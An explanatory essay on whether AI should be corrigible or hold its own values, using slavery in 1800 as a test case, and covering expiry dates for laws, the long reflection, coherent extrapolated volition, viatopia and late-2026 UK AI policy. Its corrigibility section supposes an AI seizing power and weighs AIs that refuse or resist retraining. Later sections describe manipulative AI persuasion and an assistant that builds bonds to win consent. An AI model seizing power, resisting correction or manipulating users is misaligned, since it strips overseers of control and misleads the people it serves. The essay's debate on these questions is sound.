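| Coherent extrapolated volition | A method for predicting what people would want | The AI, following its predictions | The method starts from the wrong place |
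| Viatopia | Conditions for finding a good future | Society as a whole | The conditions conflict |

### Obedient AI and good AI

*How to Make the Future Better* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) distinguishes value alignment and corrigibility from control, which means making an AI unable to do harm even if it tried. For example, other systems could watch it and report to people who can shut it down.

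A corrigible AI in 1800 would have stopped supporting slavery as soon as its controllers told it to. This is an advantage, because nobody would have had to get its values right at the start. But its controllers would have either profited from slavery or needed the votes of people who did. The AI would have hunted fugitives for them, removing much of the pressure that eventually changed the law.

An AI with good values of its own would have refused to hunt fugitives from slavery. MacAskill also hopes that such an AI would give better advice, just as a president does better with advisers of good character than with cronies. If it seized power, it might at least leave people a flourishing society on Earth and take only resources beyond the solar system. However, a planter in 1800 would have considered an AI defective if it refused to return fugitives. An AI convinced that slavery was right would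 have resisted abolitionists just as firmly, and asking either AI how confident it was would not have settled who was right.

MacAskill suggests giving AI the aim of doing whatever is actually good, together with a sound way of finding out what that is. An AI may correct a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning, but it is more likely to try to preserve slightly wrong values. He doubts that companies will build such an AI, because they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial. He also accepts that this aim may conflict with corrigibility, since an AI that revises its own values is harder to keep under control.

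Under a mixed design, the AI may refuse to take part in a serious wrong but may not resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic's constitution for Claude roughly follows this design. An AI like this in 1800 would have refused to catch people escaping slavery, and its owners would have retrained it until it complied. The refusal might have caused a public argument, but it would not have protected anyone for long.

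A stronger mixture would require the AI and its controllers to agree before anything drastic happened. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI has bad values and, independently, a 30 per cent chance that its controllers do. If harm requires both to have bad values, its probability is 6 per cent. But either could also block a needed reform, and there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one has bad values. It is also doubtful that the two risks are independent, since an AI that had learned its values from the ruling class of 1800 would have shared that class's errors.

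### Expiry dates

Agreements that last too long are more dangerous when AI can enforce them. Forethought expects that two countries able to inspect each other's AI could bind their armies and police to a treaty indefinitely. MacAskill therefore proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. The term could also depend on how much computation has been done, because if AI systems did a century's worth of thinking each year, a 20-year agreement would span 2,000 years' worth of thinking.

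Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

The US Constitution also put an expiry date on one protection for slavery. It prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and no amendment could remove this protection sooner. Congress passed a ban in 1807, which took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. Slavery itself had no expiry date, and by 1860 nearly four million people in the country were enslaved.

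Renewal can become a formality. In 2001 Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date also helps little if one country has become so powerful by then that it no longer needs the others' consent. Expiry dates suit decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well, such as what rights AI systems should have or who should own resources in space. They are much less suitable for safeguards against tyranny, because plotters could prepare for the date when a ban on coups ended.

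### A long reflection

Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be before committing itself. A pause of decades or centuries would be very hard to agree on in advance. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the country leading in AI start by pausing development for a month, which its leaders could extend if they needed more time.

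The same approach could work for a constitution. Once human-level AI existed and was aligned, representatives of every country would have a month to write rules for the world after that. They might adopt a constitution that lasted only a year and then negotiate again. MacAskill thinks the whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people insisted on working everything out without AI advisers. This is a benign version of how a ruler could turn a short hold on power into a permanent one. It carries the same risk, because whoever enforces the pause also gains time to entrench themselves.

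A long reflection would also need the kind of central power that Hanson warns against in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. If such a power had begun a long reflection in 1800, it might have kept slavery in place while free people debated it. A supporter can answer that the reflection should postpone only irreversible choices, and that societies can free people without waiting for a complete moral theory. This is a good answer, but it depends on the people in charge seeing that a wrong is urgent, and most of those in power in 1800 did not see slavery that way.

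### Predicting what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that an AI could do much of people's reflecting for them. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B. Similarly, the AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...". It would act where those wishes agreed and leave options open where they depended on choices people had not yet made. If its predictions became too uncertain, it would stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

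Yudkowsky says slavery once seemed normal and harmless, and he expects later generations to be horrified by some common practice today. His possible examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. The AI would predict that horror and change the rules in advance. If it found that people would not want to live under their own predicted wishes, it would replace itself with something they did want or shut down.

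This might have worked in 1800, because many defenders of slavery held false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and those people's wishes would have counted too. A minority could also prevail under the rules Yudkowsky first sketched, in which a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

But Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers who build the first version of the AI choose its starting point, and that different starting points might lead to different final answers. Programmers in 1800 could have left enslaved people out of their definition of humanity, and the AI would then have predicted only what free people would want.

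The method also requires a great deal of trust. Yudkowsky says that among people, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, because people are too ready to interfere in someone else's life for that person's own good. He thinks an AI calls for different precautions, but a person who disagreed with the AI's account of what she would want if she were wiser would have no independent way to check it.

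### Viatopia

MacAskill's idea of viatopia does not require anyone to know where humanity should end up. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but would still benefit from a good education. MacAskill rejects designing an ideal society, because utopias that earlier generations admired often look terrible to their descendants. He also thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time, as Karl Popper recommended, is not enough, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need some way to choose between them.

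His provisional list of conditions includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. People would also need to keep many options open, want to reflect on their values, and hold debates in which better arguments tend to win. These arrangements must be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

American history suggests that some of these conditions matter much more than others. In the decades after 1800 the country grew richer and adopted new technology, including the cotton gin, which made slavery more profitable. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. Growing wealth without open debate therefore helped slavery expand. The list also leaves a conflict between stability and openness to change unresolved, because every arrangement that nobody can overturn removes some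 options. MacAskill does not yet say who would decide when stability had gone too far.

### What waiting costs

Delaying a change harms the people it would have helped. Pennsylvania's abolition law of 1780 freed nobody who was already enslaved, and it freed children born afterwards only when they turned 28. If societies delayed advanced AI, they would harm people whose illnesses it could have cured.

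About 60 million people die each year, or five million a month. If AI would have prevented all of these deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a one-month pause would lead to five million deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the pause would save as many lives as were lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by about 0.06 percentage points. A one-year pause would have to lower the risk by 0.75 points.

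The case for caution is much stronger if future people count. If only people alive today count, a long reflection is hard to justify, because its main benefit is better values in the distant future, which none of them would live to see unless medicine kept advancing in the meantime. Postponing only the choices that are hard to reverse, such as who owns other star systems, would help, because medical research could continue. This would be difficult if the same AI systems drove both the research and those choices.

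### When openness goes wrong

Keeping values open to change also means that a society can abandon good ones, as France did when it restored slavery in 1802. Someone who is sure that slavery is wrong therefore has a reason to ban it permanently instead of trusting each generation to vote the right way. The principled case for this particular ban is that enslaved people cannot speak freely or vote, so slavery disables the means a society could use to correct it. The same reasoning supports permanent protection for free speech and elections.

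It does not settle disputes about abortion or animals, where people disagree about whose interests count. Supporters of slavery also thought their cause too important to leave open. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have protected slavery in the states from any later amendment. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it, and it never took effect.

People may also reach a bad conclusion because someone has steered their reflection. Forethought warns that very persuasive AI could give power to whoever used it first. It also warns that people might face so many sophisticated arguments for false claims that they could not tell which AI to trust. The AI of 1800 could have answered each abolitionist pamphlet with a more persuasive one, without needing to censor any.

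Even a rule that requires consent may not prevent this. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that always asks before taking important actions but gradually builds such a close bond with its users that they agree to things they would once have refused. It still follows the rule, but their consent no longer protects them. A vote to renew a constitution could stop protecting voters in the same way. Spizzirri concludes that an AI's values must keep developing in response to the world they govern, but admits that nobody knows whether they can. Values that respond to a manipulated public could also get worse.

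MacAskill nevertheless expects people to use AI advice too little rather than too much. He suggests an independent agency to rate models on whether they help users form accurate beliefs and make good decisions. The agency could expose a persuasive but misleading model if neither companies nor governments controlled its ratings.

### Human control in late 2026

Governments and AI companies mostly favour keeping people in charge of AI, but they disagree about which people. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Second, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should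 be able to check that developers are managing the risks. Fourth, AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The institute also believes, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, but acknowledges that the world cannot wait until then to act.

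Britain has little power to enforce these principles. In October, the institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill.

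President Trump has rejected international guardrails for AI. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future. OpenAI also wants people to stay in control, while Anthropic keeps the final say in safety disputes about Claude.

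All of these positions are closer to corrigibility than to giving AI independent values. That makes sense while nobody can reliably check an AI's values, but human control by itself would not have freed enslaved people in 1800, because the people in control were keeping them enslaved. The disclosure and independent checks that Burnham calls for could do more for later generations, because they would help people outside government and the companies find out which values an AI was enforcing in time to object.
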